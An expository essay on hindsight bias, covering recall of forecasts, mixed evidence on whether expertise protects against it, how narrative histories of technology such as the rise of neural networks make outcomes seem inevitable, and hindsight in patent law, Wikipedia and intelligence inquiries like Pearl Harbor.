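Several readers objected that a forecast is the number a person gave, and that later events can't change it. Dorst replied that the number may not have accurately reflected the person's opinion. That may be true, but researchers using a memory design ask participants to repeat the number they gave, so a mismatch between that number and their opinion doesn't justify recalling a different number.

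The outcome can still be a useful clue to a forgotten forecast. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster gives 30% to 100 events and 70% to another 100, then forgets which were which. In the first group 30 events happen, and in the second 70 do. For each of the 100 events that happened, her best guess about her forecast is 58%. This is 28 points too high for 30 of them and 12 points too low for the other 70. The errors cancel out, so her reconstructed forecasts for these events have the same average as her original ones.

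Sensible use of the outcome therefore makes individual recollections wrong without producing an overall shift. Fischhoff and Beyth's students, by contrast, mostly recalled giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. This isn't conclusive, because they all judged the same short lists of outcomes, and a few surprising ones could have skewed the result. The argument doesn't apply to trivia questions, where guesses fall on both sides of the correct answer. Someone who trusts her general knowledge but has forgotten her guess will sensibly choose a number near the truth. That number will usually be closer to the truth than her original guess, whether the guess was too high or too low.

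None of this applies if the forecaster can look up what she wrote. If she wrote 30%, she predicted 30%, even if the outcome has given her good reason to think her evidence supported 58%.

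## Whether expertise protects against hindsight bias

Many forecasts leave no record, so people have to rely on memory or on someone's judgment, often an expert's, of how things looked at the time. Experts might be better or worse than other people at making that judgment.

### Two opposed predictions

In the RAFT model, people misremember their choices when they use the outcome to fill gaps in their knowledge, as Peter did with Bush's charisma. An expert has fewer gaps to fill. Hertwig and colleagues simulated the model on a computer and found that the more a simulated person knew beforehand, the smaller the bias. Even false knowledge could reduce it. If Peter had been wrongly sure that Bush was dull, he would have had no gap to fill and would have remembered betting on Gore.

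Experts may also understand better how much outcomes depend on luck. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of Robert Falcon Scott, who froze to death with his companions on the way back from the South Pole in 1912. The historian Roland Huntford questioned many of Scott's decisions, such as having the men pull their own sledge. The American scientist Susan Solomon compared the expedition's weather notes with 17 years of data from Antarctic weather stations and concluded that a rare spell of extreme cold had ruined a workable plan. Her knowledge of the weather may have kept her from seeing the deaths as inevitable, though authors writing about the same expedition also have reasons to exaggerate their differences.

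Expert knowledge could also strengthen hindsight bias. According to Roese and Vohs, new information that closely fits what a person already knows makes the past feel clear, and so easier to "predict" afterwards, and a better story produces a stronger bias. An economist can explain a currency crisis within minutes of hearing about it, while her neighbour may stay puzzled and remember being surprised. The economist also has a reputation to protect, which gives her a reason to remember seeing the crisis coming or, if she plainly didn't, to find an excuse.

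### Why the two meta-analyses disagree

Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, found a smaller bias in studies where participants were familiar with the task. Hertwig and colleagues put this difference at a correlation of 0.42, corrected for sampling error, and call it medium to large. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 252 effect sizes from 95 studies. Weber, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts*, report that this meta-analysis found that expertise made no difference.

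Neither result is very secure. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham labelled each study as familiar or unfamiliar, so they compared different experiments rather than experts and novices who had answered the same questions. Both they and Guilbault and colleagues also found that "almanac" questions, such as the height of a tower, can produce an unusually large bias. Few people know the answers to such questions. If many of the "unfamiliar" studies used them, the type of question may explain part of the apparent effect of expertise.

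Weber and colleagues point out that Guilbault and colleagues defined expertise loosely, counting physicians as experts on any diagnostic task although many physicians seldom diagnose anything in their daily work. Grouping these physicians with real experts could hide a difference between experts and novices.

### Knowing a subject and feeling expert

In *The Effects of Expertise on the Hindsight Bias*, Knoll and Arkes (2016) tried to separate knowing a lot about a subject from merely feeling knowledgeable about it. In their first experiment, participants read an essay about either baseball or dogs and then answered questions about the baseball essay. Some of those who had read it had to answer as if they had not. Participants also took a quiz on the rules and terminology of baseball, which measured how much they knew about the sport. The more they knew, the worse they were at answering as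 if they had never read the essay. Knowledgeable participants probably connected each new fact with things they already knew and soon couldn't tell which facts came from the essay.

In the second experiment, participants ranked five topics by how expert they considered themselves, and rated how strongly they felt they knew the answers to questions on each. One group then answered the questions, while another saw the answers and estimated the probability that they would have known them. Both hindsight bias and the feeling of knowing were greater on topics where people considered themselves more expert.

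In the third experiment, Knoll and Arkes manipulated people's beliefs about their own expertise, but neither the feeling of knowing nor the bias changed. They concluded that expertise makes the bias worse only when it comes with a feeling of knowing, which people probably get only by acquiring their expertise naturally. That may be right, but the third experiment gives it little support, because it did not change the feeling of knowing and so could not show how such a change affects the bias.

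### Recalling one's own forecast

Poker players gave almost the opposite result. In the first of two experiments in *Domain Knowledge and Hindsight Bias among Poker Players* (2013), players who rated themselves as more expert showed less bias. The second experiment tested players' knowledge of poker and used both standard designs. Players who knew more showed less bias when they recalled their own earlier judgments, but not when they estimated what they would have thought without knowing the outcome.

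This difference suggests that expertise mainly helps people recover an answer they have already given. If a good player forgets her estimate, the reasons behind it will lead her back to roughly the same figure. Knoll and Arkes's participants had given no earlier answer to recover, which may be why their knowledge didn't help.

Political experts have misremembered their forecasts. In 1988 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts how likely the Soviet Communist Party was to lose its monopoly on power within five years. After the Soviet Union broke up, he asked them to recall their answers. Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the experts remembered, on average, a probability 31 percentage points higher than the one they had given. One expert who had said 20% remembered saying 70%. That shift is somewhat larger than the line fitted to Fischhoff and Beyth's students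 would predict.

Some of the 31 points may be ordinary forgetting, which we can't distinguish from bias using a single event. But if expertise protects strongly against hindsight bias, people who studied the Soviet Union for a living should have shown that protection on this question.

Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) also uses Isaiah Berlin's terms to divide experts into "hedgehogs", who explain events with one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many smaller ones. Hedgehogs showed more hindsight bias than foxes. This fits the causal explanation of the bias, since a big theory can supply a reason for almost any outcome. But hedgehogs also tended to give more extreme probabilities, so their memories had more room to shift when they were wrong.

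### Founders who gave up

In *An investigation of hindsight bias in nascent venture activity*, Cassar and Craig (2009) studied 198 Americans who had tried to start a business and abandoned it before it was operating. These people had a great deal of personal knowledge of what they were predicting. About 92% had put in their own money, and 41% had worked on the business full-time at some point. While still trying, they put its chance of success at 77.3% on average. After giving up, they remembered having put it at 58.8% on average.

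The founders answered two different questions. The first was how likely the business was to be operating in five years. The second was what the probability had been, "when you got involved", that it would become an operating business. Surviving for five years is harder than opening. That difference alone should have made the second figure higher, which makes the fall more striking. But the second question also refers to an earlier time. If founders became more confident between getting involved and the first interview, some of the lower figures could be accurate memories.

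Their memories were also very noisy, with a correlation of only 0.15 between the original and recalled figures. The median recalled figure was 50%, a natural guess for someone who has forgotten. The survey asked only people who had quit to recall their figures, so it can't show that failure pulled those figures down. That would require asking successful founders too and checking whether they recalled higher ones.

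In Cassar and Craig's study, founders who were already self-employed or owned a small business misremembered about as much as the others, and age didn't matter either. Cassar and Craig suggest that people prone to such biases may be more likely to become entrepreneurs, which would cancel out the benefit of experience. Founders with postgraduate education showed less bias, but this was the only one of several characteristics to reach statistical significance, so it could easily be luck. Cassar and Craig also cite a 1992 field study by Golden, which found that neither formal business education nor years spent with an organisation affected recall.

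The best experimental evidence that expertise protects against hindsight bias comes from poker players recalling their own estimates, but some experts have made large errors when recalling theirs. A poker player recalling an estimate after a short experiment has a much easier task than a political scientist recalling one from four years ago.

### Diagnosing a patient

Hal Arkes and three colleagues tested 75 practising physicians in 1981. All of them read the same case history, and one group estimated the probability of each of four possible diagnoses. The researchers told each of the other four groups that a different diagnosis was correct, then asked what probabilities they would have assigned without knowing this. The groups told that one of the least likely diagnoses was correct gave it a far higher probability than the first group did. Medical training therefore doesn't make people immune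 to hindsight bias. The study can't show whether physicians are less biased than other people, because no laypeople took part.

For a 1988 study, Neal Dawson, Arkes and others collected probability estimates from 160 physicians at clinicopathologic conferences, where hospital staff discuss a difficult case before hearing the confirmed diagnosis. Some physicians gave their estimates before the announcement and others after it. Cassar and Craig report that the bias was significantly more evident among the less experienced physicians.

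Experience may have helped by making physicians' first estimates more accurate, which leaves those estimates less room to rise once the diagnosis is confirmed. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare experienced and inexperienced physicians on cases where both groups start from about the same estimate. Until they do, the evidence shows only that experienced physicians have less hindsight bias than trainees, but still have some.

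### Judging risk and negligence

Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich tested 167 American federal magistrate judges in *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001). Each judge read about a case that had gone to a court of appeals, along with one of three results, and said which result had been most likely beforehand. About 81% of those who read that the appeals court had upheld the original decision chose that result, compared with 28% and 40% of the judges in the other two groups.

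Some of this difference may be reasonable. Appeals court judges are expert lawyers, so their ruling is good evidence about which side had the stronger case. An accident usually reveals much less about whether somebody was careless, so judgments of negligence are a better test of hindsight bias.

Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises a later study on that question. According to its introduction, nearly all earlier work on negligence had tested students or potential jurors, who usually found a defendant negligent more often when they knew harm had occurred. The evidence on judges had been "sparse and mixed", but this study found that hindsight biased them as well. A legal career therefore doesn't seem to remove the bias, even though the law explicitly requires judges to consider only what the defendant could have known.

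*Hindsight bias among psychiatrists* (LeBourgeois, Pinals and colleagues, 2007) gave hypothetical cases to 235 general and forensic psychiatrists. Those who knew the outcome rated the risk of suicide about 0.6 standard deviations higher than those who didn't. Weber and colleagues report that the forensic psychiatrists were less biased than the general psychiatrists, and suggest that forensic specialists learn caution because colleagues, lawyers and judges routinely scrutinize their assessments.

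Weber and colleagues then compared 52 first-year psychology students with 49 professionals who worked with offenders. Everyone read half a page about a young man who had killed his mother and seemed to present a fairly low risk. Some also read that he had later committed a violent offence, and some of these were told to disregard it. Everyone rated, from 0 to 100, how likely he was, at the time of his release, to reoffend. The table gives the average ratings, with the number of people in brackets.

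| | Outcome not given | Outcome given | Outcome given, with instruction to ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 57.4 (17) | 78.5 (19) | 63.9 (16) |
| Experts | 44.6 (14) | 49.7 (22) | 45.2 (13) |

Knowing the outcome raised the novices' ratings by 21 points and the experts' by only 5. The experts started lower, so the upper limit of the scale can't explain their smaller rise. But Weber and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, and finding a significant rise only among the novices doesn't establish that the groups differ. The difference between the two rises is about 16 points, with a standard error of about 10, calculated from the published averages and spreads, so it could easily be due to chance.

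The ratings in the middle column may also reflect reasonable learning, because nobody asked those participants to set the outcome aside. Novices knew less about such cases, so they had more to learn from the outcome. The last column is closer to Fischhoff's test. There, novices rated the risk about 7 points higher than uninformed novices did, which was not a significant difference, and the experts' rating hardly changed. Weber and colleagues treat the instruction as a successful remedy for novices, but the results could equally mean that neither group had much of the bias to begin with.

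### Making the next forecast

Experts can know their subject well and still draw the wrong lesson from an earlier forecast. After giving up on their start-ups, the founders in Cassar and Craig's study put the chances of a similar start-up at 61.3% on average. They had apparently become more cautious, since they had originally given their own businesses a 77.3% chance. But they remembered giving them 58.8%, which is close to their new estimate, so a typical founder would see little sign that she had been too optimistic. About 86% thought another start-up of theirs would have a better chance than the last.

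Calibration may protect against hindsight bias more than knowledge does. Bernstein and colleagues report that overconfidence increases the bias and that well-calibrated confidence reduces it. If so, a weather forecaster who compares her probabilities with the actual weather every day should be better protected than a historian who knows far more but never checks his predictions against outcomes.

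None of these studies tested AI researchers. Those who often predict the results of their own experiments get quick and fairly clear feedback, as poker players do. When they predict what the whole field will achieve in ten years, they are closer to Tetlock's political experts. Only comparing their recorded forecasts with what they remember predicting could show whether they make the same errors.

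## How stories make technological change look inevitable

Many people who judge old predictions about a technology never made one themselves, so they have no prediction of their own to misremember. They know the period mainly from histories, whose writers already knew which technology had succeeded.

### Descriptions that depend on later events

"The Thirty Years War began in 1618" is true, but nobody could have written it in 1618, because nobody knew how long the war would last. The philosopher Arthur Danto, who discussed this example in *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965), called such statements narrative sentences because they describe one event by referring to a later one. Histories of technology are full of them. "In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt laid the foundations of deep learning" describes Rosenblatt's work by naming a field that emerged decades later.

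Danto imagined an "ideal chronicler" who knows everything that has happened so far and can analyse it without limit. In *Predicting history*, Risi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) explain why even this chronicler would miss the significance of some events. The chronicler would have had to predict the French Revolution, and how it would change people's ideas of sovereignty, to see on 14 July 1789 what the storming of the Bastille would mean to later historians.

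A narrative sentence can be accurate, and it misleads only when readers assume that an event's later significance was visible at the time. A scientist who paid no attention to Rosenblatt in 1958 then seems to have overlooked deep learning, although she overlooked only a machine that sorted simple patterns.

In *The Black Swan* (2007), Nassim Nicholas Taleb describes the "narrative fallacy", the habit of tying facts together with an explanation, which makes people feel they understand the facts better than they do. He argues that a story is easier to remember than a list of unconnected facts, so people keep the story and forget whatever doesn't fit it. Unlike Danto's sentences, which are true, the causal links in these stories may be false. People look for causes even without historians, but a published history gives thousands of readers the same explanation.

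### How the losing technologies disappear

In 1900 American manufacturers built about 4,200 cars, of which roughly 40% ran on steam, 38% on electricity and 22% on petrol. A history of the car that runs from Nikolaus Otto's engine to Karl Benz to Henry Ford can be accurate and still leave out most of the cars built that year. In such a history, each improvement to the petrol engine looks like a step towards its victory. Engineers were also improving boilers and batteries, and those improvements would look just as purposeful if steam or electricity had won.

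Leaving out the losers also makes it hard to tell why the winner won. Suppose twenty companies back rival designs, and all twenty founders stubbornly ignore their critics. One company succeeds, and its historian credits the founder's stubbornness. This can't be what set the company apart, because the other nineteen founders were equally stubborn, but readers who have never heard of them can't know that.

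Histories also tend to omit events that seemed momentous at the time but came to nothing. Risi and colleagues measured how common these were in American diplomacy. They studied 1,952,029 cables from 1973 to 1979, of which State Department historians later chose 1,723 for the official published record of American foreign policy. The researchers combined 22 features of each cable, such as its secrecy classification and whether the sender had marked it for the president or secretary of state, to estimate how important it had seemed when it was sent.

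Eight of the ten highest-scoring cables concerned major events such as the Iranian Revolution. But across the whole collection, the highest-scoring cables were only four percentage points more likely than the lowest-scoring ones to appear in the official record.

The researchers also built a machine-learning model that could use the text of the cables, as a rough version of Danto's chronicler. They trained it on the historians' selections for 1973 to 1978 and tested it on the 321,654 cables from 1979, of which the historians had chosen 168. The table shows how the model and the simple importance score did on those cables.

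| | Cables picked out | Chosen by historians | Chosen cables missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance score | 770 | 17 | 151 |
| Machine-learning model | 200 | 27 | 141 |

Only about 2% of the cables the score picked out ended up in the official record. But a cable it picked out was still about 42 times as likely to be there as an average cable from that year, so a cable's features did give some indication of its later significance. One cable the model rated very low concerned a policy against hiring gay people. It was unclassified and administrative, but scholars can now see it as part of the history of gay rights.

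The test probably makes prediction look harder than it was. Of the model's 173 wrong picks, 83 were about the same subjects as its correct ones, and the historians may have chosen a different cable about the same event. If those 83 count as correct, the model's success rate rises from 13.5% to 55%. The importance score is also an imperfect record of what diplomats thought, because two historians chose its features and weights decades later, and a diplomat may mark a cable secret without expecting anyone to remember it.

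Even so, far more cables seemed momentous than the historians could use. Matthew Connelly, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that there is "a kind of narcissism of the present". Someone who finds an old article that correctly announced a technological revolution should therefore ask how many other revolutions people were announcing at the time.

### Running the same history eight times

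Historians can observe only one course of events, but Salganik, Dodds and Watts created several in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They invited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 unknown songs and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest, split among eight "worlds", also saw how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads in each world.

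If quality had determined the songs' success, the same ones should have won in all eight worlds. The researchers measured quality by how popular each song was among people who couldn't see the download counts. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first time, they displayed the songs in a random order. The second time, they ranked them by downloads, which made earlier participants' choices more noticeable. Popular songs then became even more popular, but it became harder to predict which songs they would be. Salganik and colleagues point out that when people influence one another more, they appear to agree more, so a song's success seems predictable in retrospect. Someone who saw only one world would see a clear favourite and could easily explain its success by the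 song's qualities.

Salganik and Watts (2009) found similar results with a different group of participants. *Leading the Herd Astray* describes another experiment, in which researchers reversed the songs' popularity rankings and showed the false figures to new participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the reversal did not last across the market as a whole, partly because the very best songs recovered.

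Quality probably matters more for technologies than for songs. If one engine needs half as much fuel as another, popularity can't cancel that advantage. But people also choose a technology because others have chosen it. Drivers want petrol stations and mechanics, and researchers want colleagues and shared software. The stronger these influences are, the more likely a different technology could have won. The music experiments can't show how strong these influences were for any particular technology.

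### Inventions that seem obvious afterwards

In the United States, an inventor can't patent something that would already have been obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field. Patent examiners and courts therefore have to judge how an invention would have looked to someone who hadn't seen it, even though they have seen it themselves.

*Patently Non-Obvious* (Mandel, 2006) reports the first experimental evidence of hindsight bias in patent law. The bias distorted decisions more than expected, and more than it distorts other legal judgments. Jury instructions that explained the bias and warned against it didn't help, which fits Fischhoff's conclusion about warnings.

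Knowing about an invention can reasonably have some effect on how people judge it. Engineers working on an unsolved problem can't be sure it has a solution, but anyone who has seen the invention knows it does. This doesn't justify calling the invention obvious, because legally, obviousness depends on how the invention would have looked to people who lacked that knowledge.

For years, the American appeals court that hears patent cases used a stricter test. To show that a combination of known parts was obvious, a challenger had to identify an earlier teaching, suggestion or motivation to combine them. The test was meant largely to protect against hindsight, since it required evidence from before the invention. In 2007 the Supreme Court rejected rigid use of the test. A rigid test can miss obvious combinations, because people don't always write down what everyone in their field finds obvious.

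Tan (2022) found signs of hindsight bias in real patent applications, using applicants' written objections and the rejections that examiners later reversed. Tan theorizes that examiners are more likely to overestimate obviousness when inventors move into less familiar areas of technology. Reversals are only indirect evidence of hindsight bias, because an examiner may also reverse a rejection unaffected by hindsight after the applicant narrows the claim or supplies new information.

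### Hindsight in Wikipedia articles

Wikipedia keeps every old version of its articles, so researchers can compare an article from before an event with one from afterwards. *Biases in the production and reception of collective knowledge* (Oeberst, von der Beck and colleagues, 2017) did this for a wide range of events. Most of the articles showed no hindsight bias, but those about disasters did.

*Wikipedia outperforms individuals when it comes to hindsight bias* (Oeberst, von der Beck and colleagues, 2019) then compared Wikipedia articles with people. The researchers questioned participants before and after a state election, and had other participants rate how strongly the old and new versions of the Wikipedia article suggested a particular result. Only the people showed hindsight bias.

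In *What determines hindsight bias in written work?*, Meuer, Nestler and Oeberst (2022) found the bias more widely. They examined 40 real articles and ran three experiments in which 720 people wrote or edited articles. The bias depended on how much an event made people want an explanation and how much information was available about its causes. Content policies like Wikipedia's had no detectable effect.

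This may explain why the election article did better. An article about an election can consist largely of candidates, polls and results, but readers of an article about a disaster want to know what caused it. Histories of technology are more like articles about disasters, because their readers usually want to know why one technology succeeded and another failed.

An article can become biased without containing anything false. According to *I knew it all along*, the later version of the Fukushima article suggested a coming disaster mainly because it included facts that people had known before the accident but hadn't put in the article, such as the risks of that type of reactor. Editors have good reason to add these facts after an accident, but readers go wrong if they assume the risks stood out as clearly before it.

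In an experiment from the same work, 176 people wrote Wikipedia-style articles about a fictitious Spanish dam. All of them had the same eleven short newspaper reports, but only some learned that the dam had collapsed. Three raters rated from 1 to 5 how strongly each article suggested a disaster. The average was 2.49 for writers who knew about the collapse and 1.92 for those who didn't. Writing together instead of alone made no significant difference.

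Readers can also pick up the bias from an article, as they did with the one on Fukushima. In another experiment from the same study, people who read the biased Wikipedia article about an accident at a Russian power station judged the accident more inevitable than people who had only learned that it happened.

It can be hard to identify which words in a text make an outcome seem inevitable. In *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026), two trained annotators searched 50 news articles for passages likely to trigger any of nine biases. They agreed more about which articles contained triggers for hindsight bias than they did for any other bias, but less about where in the articles those triggers were. Perhaps an outcome often seems inevitable because of how the writer selected and arranged the facts, rather than because of any single sentence.

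### Changing one thing in the past

In counterfactual history, historians try to recover the missing alternatives by asking what would have happened if an earlier event had gone differently. This needs rules, because anyone can invent a different past. Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed several in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). A historian should change something that could plausibly have been different, leave as much else as possible unchanged, and use well-supported generalisations to work out the consequences. She should also state what evidence would count against her account.

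The electric starter may have helped to finish off the electric car, but it can't have decided the contest, because petrol cars had been far outselling electric ones for years when Cadillac introduced it in 1912. The starter did remove a disadvantage of petrol cars, whose early drivers had to crank the engine by hand, which was tiring and sometimes broke their arms. A historian could therefore argue that many drivers would have stayed with electric cars if the starter had arrived ten years later. But that argument implies that electric cars were still serious competitors in 1912, which the sales contradict.

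Even claims about what did happen can be tested this way. *Predicting The Past* (2026) treats conclusions that historians draw without direct evidence as implicit predictions about what the archives will show. For example, at least one historian concluded that Britain's First World War debts to the United States had effectively stopped being an issue by 1940 because Churchill and Roosevelt had become so close. Documents discovered later show that the debts continued to cause diplomatic tension for decades.

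Experts don't always welcome such exercises. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow studied professional observers of world politics. These experts were quicker to reject suggestions that history had nearly gone another way the more they believed in a general law that explained the outcome, and the more they liked definite explanations.

Imagining alternatives in detail caused a different problem. Tetlock and Lebow asked experts about the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which ended peacefully. Some estimated the chance of a violent ending as a whole, while others estimated the chance of each kind of violent ending, such as a local conflict or one that spread. Dividing up the possibilities, which psychologists call unpacking, made violence seem likelier overall. For example, an expert might give peace 70% and violence 30%, but then give the separate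 kinds of violence probabilities that add up to 45%, making an impossible total of 115%. Experts with less need for definite explanations were especially prone to this error.

Listing ten alternatives made the outcome seem more certain to Sanna and Schwarz's participants, who struggled to think of that many, but less certain to Tetlock and Lebow's experts, who had categories to start from. Without vivid alternatives the past can seem too certain, but they can also make it seem too uncertain. A historian can guard against this by making her probabilities add up to 100% and by breaking down the real outcome in as much detail as the alternatives.

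### Neural networks before 2012

In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, a simple neural network that learned to sort patterns. It multiplied each input by a number called a weight, added the results and output "yes" if the total was above a threshold. It adjusted the weights whenever its output was wrong.

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that there were important tasks such networks could not do efficiently, or at all, with only one layer of adjustable weights. The best-known example of the problem is to answer "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. If the weights are *a* and *b* and the threshold is *t*, the requirements are:

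- *a* > *t* and *b* > *t*, because either input alone should produce a "yes"
- *t* ≥ 0, because no input should produce a "no"
- *a* + *b* ≤ *t*, because both inputs together should produce a "no"

But if *a* and *b* are each greater than *t*, their sum is greater than 2*t*, and so greater than *t*. The requirements contradict each other, so no choice of weights will work. A second layer solves the problem, but researchers in 1969 had no widely known and practical way to train one.

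Mikel Olazaran's *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996) disputes the familiar story that the proofs in the book *Perceptrons* were enough by themselves to end most research on neural networks for more than a decade. Researchers could have taken the proofs as a reason to work on networks with more layers. Olazaran argues that they instead took them as a reason to give up because supporters of a rival approach, symbolic AI, were establishing their field and needed to justify their claim on money and authority. When neural networks revived in the late 1980s, researchers rewrote the history of the controversy. The proofs had first been used to explain why neural networks were bound to fail, and researchers now had to fit them into a story in which neural networks came back.

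Neural networks' later success didn't follow smoothly from this revival. In the 1990s Yann LeCun and his colleagues built networks that read handwritten numbers on cheques, but in the following decade many researchers preferred other methods, such as support vector machines, whose mathematics they understood better. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won ImageNet, a competition in labelling photographs. Given five guesses per photograph, AlexNet missed the right label 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. A history that runs from Rosenblatt to AlexNet can easily leave out the years when researchers had good reasons to work on something else.

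Sara Hooker's essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it isn't better than its rivals. Neural networks need huge numbers of simple calculations that a computer can do at the same time. Graphics processors, which companies had developed largely for video games, turned out to be very good at this. AlexNet's creators trained it on two of these processors in five to six days.

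Suppose video games had been less popular and the graphics processors available in 2012 had been only a tenth as fast. Training AlexNet would have taken nearly two months. Its creators might have been willing to wait, but they could have tried far fewer designs, and someone else might have won the competition that year. But Google researchers trained a large network in 2012 on 16,000 ordinary processor cores, so wealthy companies had another way to get the computing power. Slower graphics processors would probably have delayed the success of neural networks, but it is much less clear that they would have prevented it.

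If neural networks had won by just as much on ordinary processors, that would count against Hooker's explanation. A rival method that matched AlexNet after similar investment in suitable hardware would be evidence that neural networks were not bound to win. This is hard to test, because nobody can go back and give the rivals the same money and years of work.

### Inventions that several people made independently

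Some technologies do seem to have been likely, even though nobody could have named the inventor or the date. On 14 February 1876, the US Patent Office received papers describing a telephone from both Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently. Without Bell, people would probably still have had telephones at about the same time.

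Neural networks have a similar history. Backpropagation, the standard method of training networks with several layers, calculates how much each weight contributed to an error. In the 1970s, Paul Werbos described how to use it for neural networks, and David Parker and Yann LeCun developed versions of it in the 1980s. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986. In 2011, a year before AlexNet, Dan Cireşan and his colleagues in Switzerland were winning image-recognition contests with neural networks trained on graphics processors.

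These cases are good evidence that progress didn't depend on any one person or team, but they don't show that it would have happened under different conditions, because the teams shared many of the same advantages. Cireşan's group and AlexNet's creators both used graphics processors, for example, so weaker processors would have slowed them both down. Independent invention is therefore little evidence for or against Hooker's argument.

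Lists of independent inventions also leave out everything that people could have invented but didn't. In 1979 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton showed that chance could account for many of the repeated discoveries on such lists. Suppose each possible invention has the same average number of independent inventors, *m*, in a given period. The probability that exactly *k* people invent it is then

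*e*<sup>−*m*</sup> *m*<sup>*k*</sup> / *k*!

In the early 1960s the sociologist Robert Merton reported 264 cases of independent discovery, including 179 with two discoverers and 51 with three. The last two figures give an average, *m*, of about 0.85 inventors per possible invention. With that average, 36% of possible inventions would have one inventor, 21% would have two or more, and 43% would have none. So there could be hundreds of independent discoveries even if people missed more than two fifths of what they could have found.

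The formula fits Merton's other cases less well. It predicts about 13 discoveries with four or more discoverers, but he counted 34. He may have been more likely to hear about discoveries that many people had made. If that isn't the explanation, the excess suggests that some inventions were much more likely than others, and it may be reasonable to say that somebody would have made the most likely ones before long.

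## Hindsight in inquiries into intelligence failures

People who investigate a surprise attack have the same difficulty as historians of technology, because they already know what happened. They also have to decide whether anyone was at fault, so their mistakes can end someone's career or lead a government to reform the wrong thing.

### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

On 7 December 1941 Japanese aircraft surprised the American fleet in Hawaii, although American codebreakers had been reading Japan's secret diplomatic messages for more than a year. Some people blamed negligent commanders, and others accused President Roosevelt of plotting to let the attack happen. Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962), the study that influenced Fischhoff, instead explained the surprise by distinguishing "signals", the evidence that pointed to the attack, from the "noise" of competing evidence around them.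 The table shows four of the signals.

| Signal | Who had it | How they read it |
|---|---|---|
| In September, Tokyo asked its consulate to report where ships lay in Pearl Harbor, area by area | Intelligence officers in Washington, but not the commanders in Hawaii | Japanese thoroughness, or preparation for sabotage |
| On 27 November, Washington warned that Japan might attack within days | The commanders in Hawaii | An attack on South-East Asia, perhaps with sabotage in Hawaii |
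| Japan's aircraft carriers stopped using their radios | Navy intelligence in Hawaii | The carriers were in home waters |
| Radar showed a large group of aircraft on the morning of the attack | Two radar operators and a duty officer | American bombers arriving from California |

Each reading had something in its favour. Tokyo had also asked about ships in other ports, the navy had lost track of carriers before, and a flight of American bombers was due that morning. Nobody had all four pieces of evidence. Wohlstetter thought that before the event a signal is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings". RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019) sums up her theory as a failure to see the signals amid the noise, which makes the signals sound more recognisable than she thought they were.

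Ambiguous evidence can still be useful. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016) applied a probability model to Pearl Harbor and concluded that the Japanese carriers' radio silence had been quite informative, but the Americans misinterpreted it. An attack on any particular place remained fairly improbable, but the possible damage was so great that the model might have helped commanders. However, they already knew which silence mattered when they chose the case.

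### The reports that came to nothing

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 intelligence reports precedes an attack. Some alarming feature, such as a mention of a date, appears in 90% of those reports and in 5% of the rest. Among 100,000 reports, the numbers would be:

| | Alarming feature | No alarming feature |
|---|---|---|
| An attack follows | 90 | 10 |
| No attack follows | 4,995 | 94,905 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarming reports, or about 1.8%, precede an attack. An analyst who dismisses an alarming report will therefore be right more than 98% of the time. But investigators start from an attack and look for what came before it, so they find one of the 90 and may never read any of the other 4,995.

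Alarming reports still deserve attention, because the feature has raised the probability of an attack from 0.1% to 1.8%. A precaution that would reliably prevent the harm is worth taking if the harm is more than about 57 times as bad as the precaution itself.

Several signals together can also be much stronger evidence than one. If a report had two such features, and they occurred independently, the probability of an attack would be about 24%. With three, it would be about 85%. In practice, signals often have a common cause. A military exercise can produce both troop movements and radio silence, so seeing both may be hardly stronger evidence of an attack than seeing one.

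### Analysts, readers and overseers

Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, applied the early hindsight experiments to intelligence work. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, which the CIA published in 1999, he argues that analysts remember their past estimates as more accurate than they were. Officials who read intelligence reports underestimate how much they learn from them. Overseers, such as a congressional committee investigating a failure, overestimate how foreseeable an event was. Heuer concludes that analysts' judgments are worse than the analysts think but better than their critics believe.

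He relies on the Nixon study for evidence about analysts and on the Gurkha experiments for evidence about overseers. For readers, he uses another of Fischhoff's experiments, in which about 320 people answered 75 factual questions and gave their confidence in each answer. Some of them then received 25 new questions of similar difficulty with the correct answers marked, and tried to respond as they would have without seeing those answers. They gave the correct answer a higher probability than expected on 19 of the 25 questions in one run and on 20 in another. An official who has just read a report faces much the same task when she tries to judge how much of it she already knew.

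The US Defense Department's research agency funded this research, but the participants were students. Heuer also asked several CIA analysts to recall numerical estimates they had made on two subjects. He says the results were not clear-cut but tended to support the experiments. He could find few suitable cases because analysts rarely gave numbers. He expected the bias to be even greater among foreign affairs professionals, whose careers depend on seeming accurate, but studies of other experts are too mixed to support that prediction.

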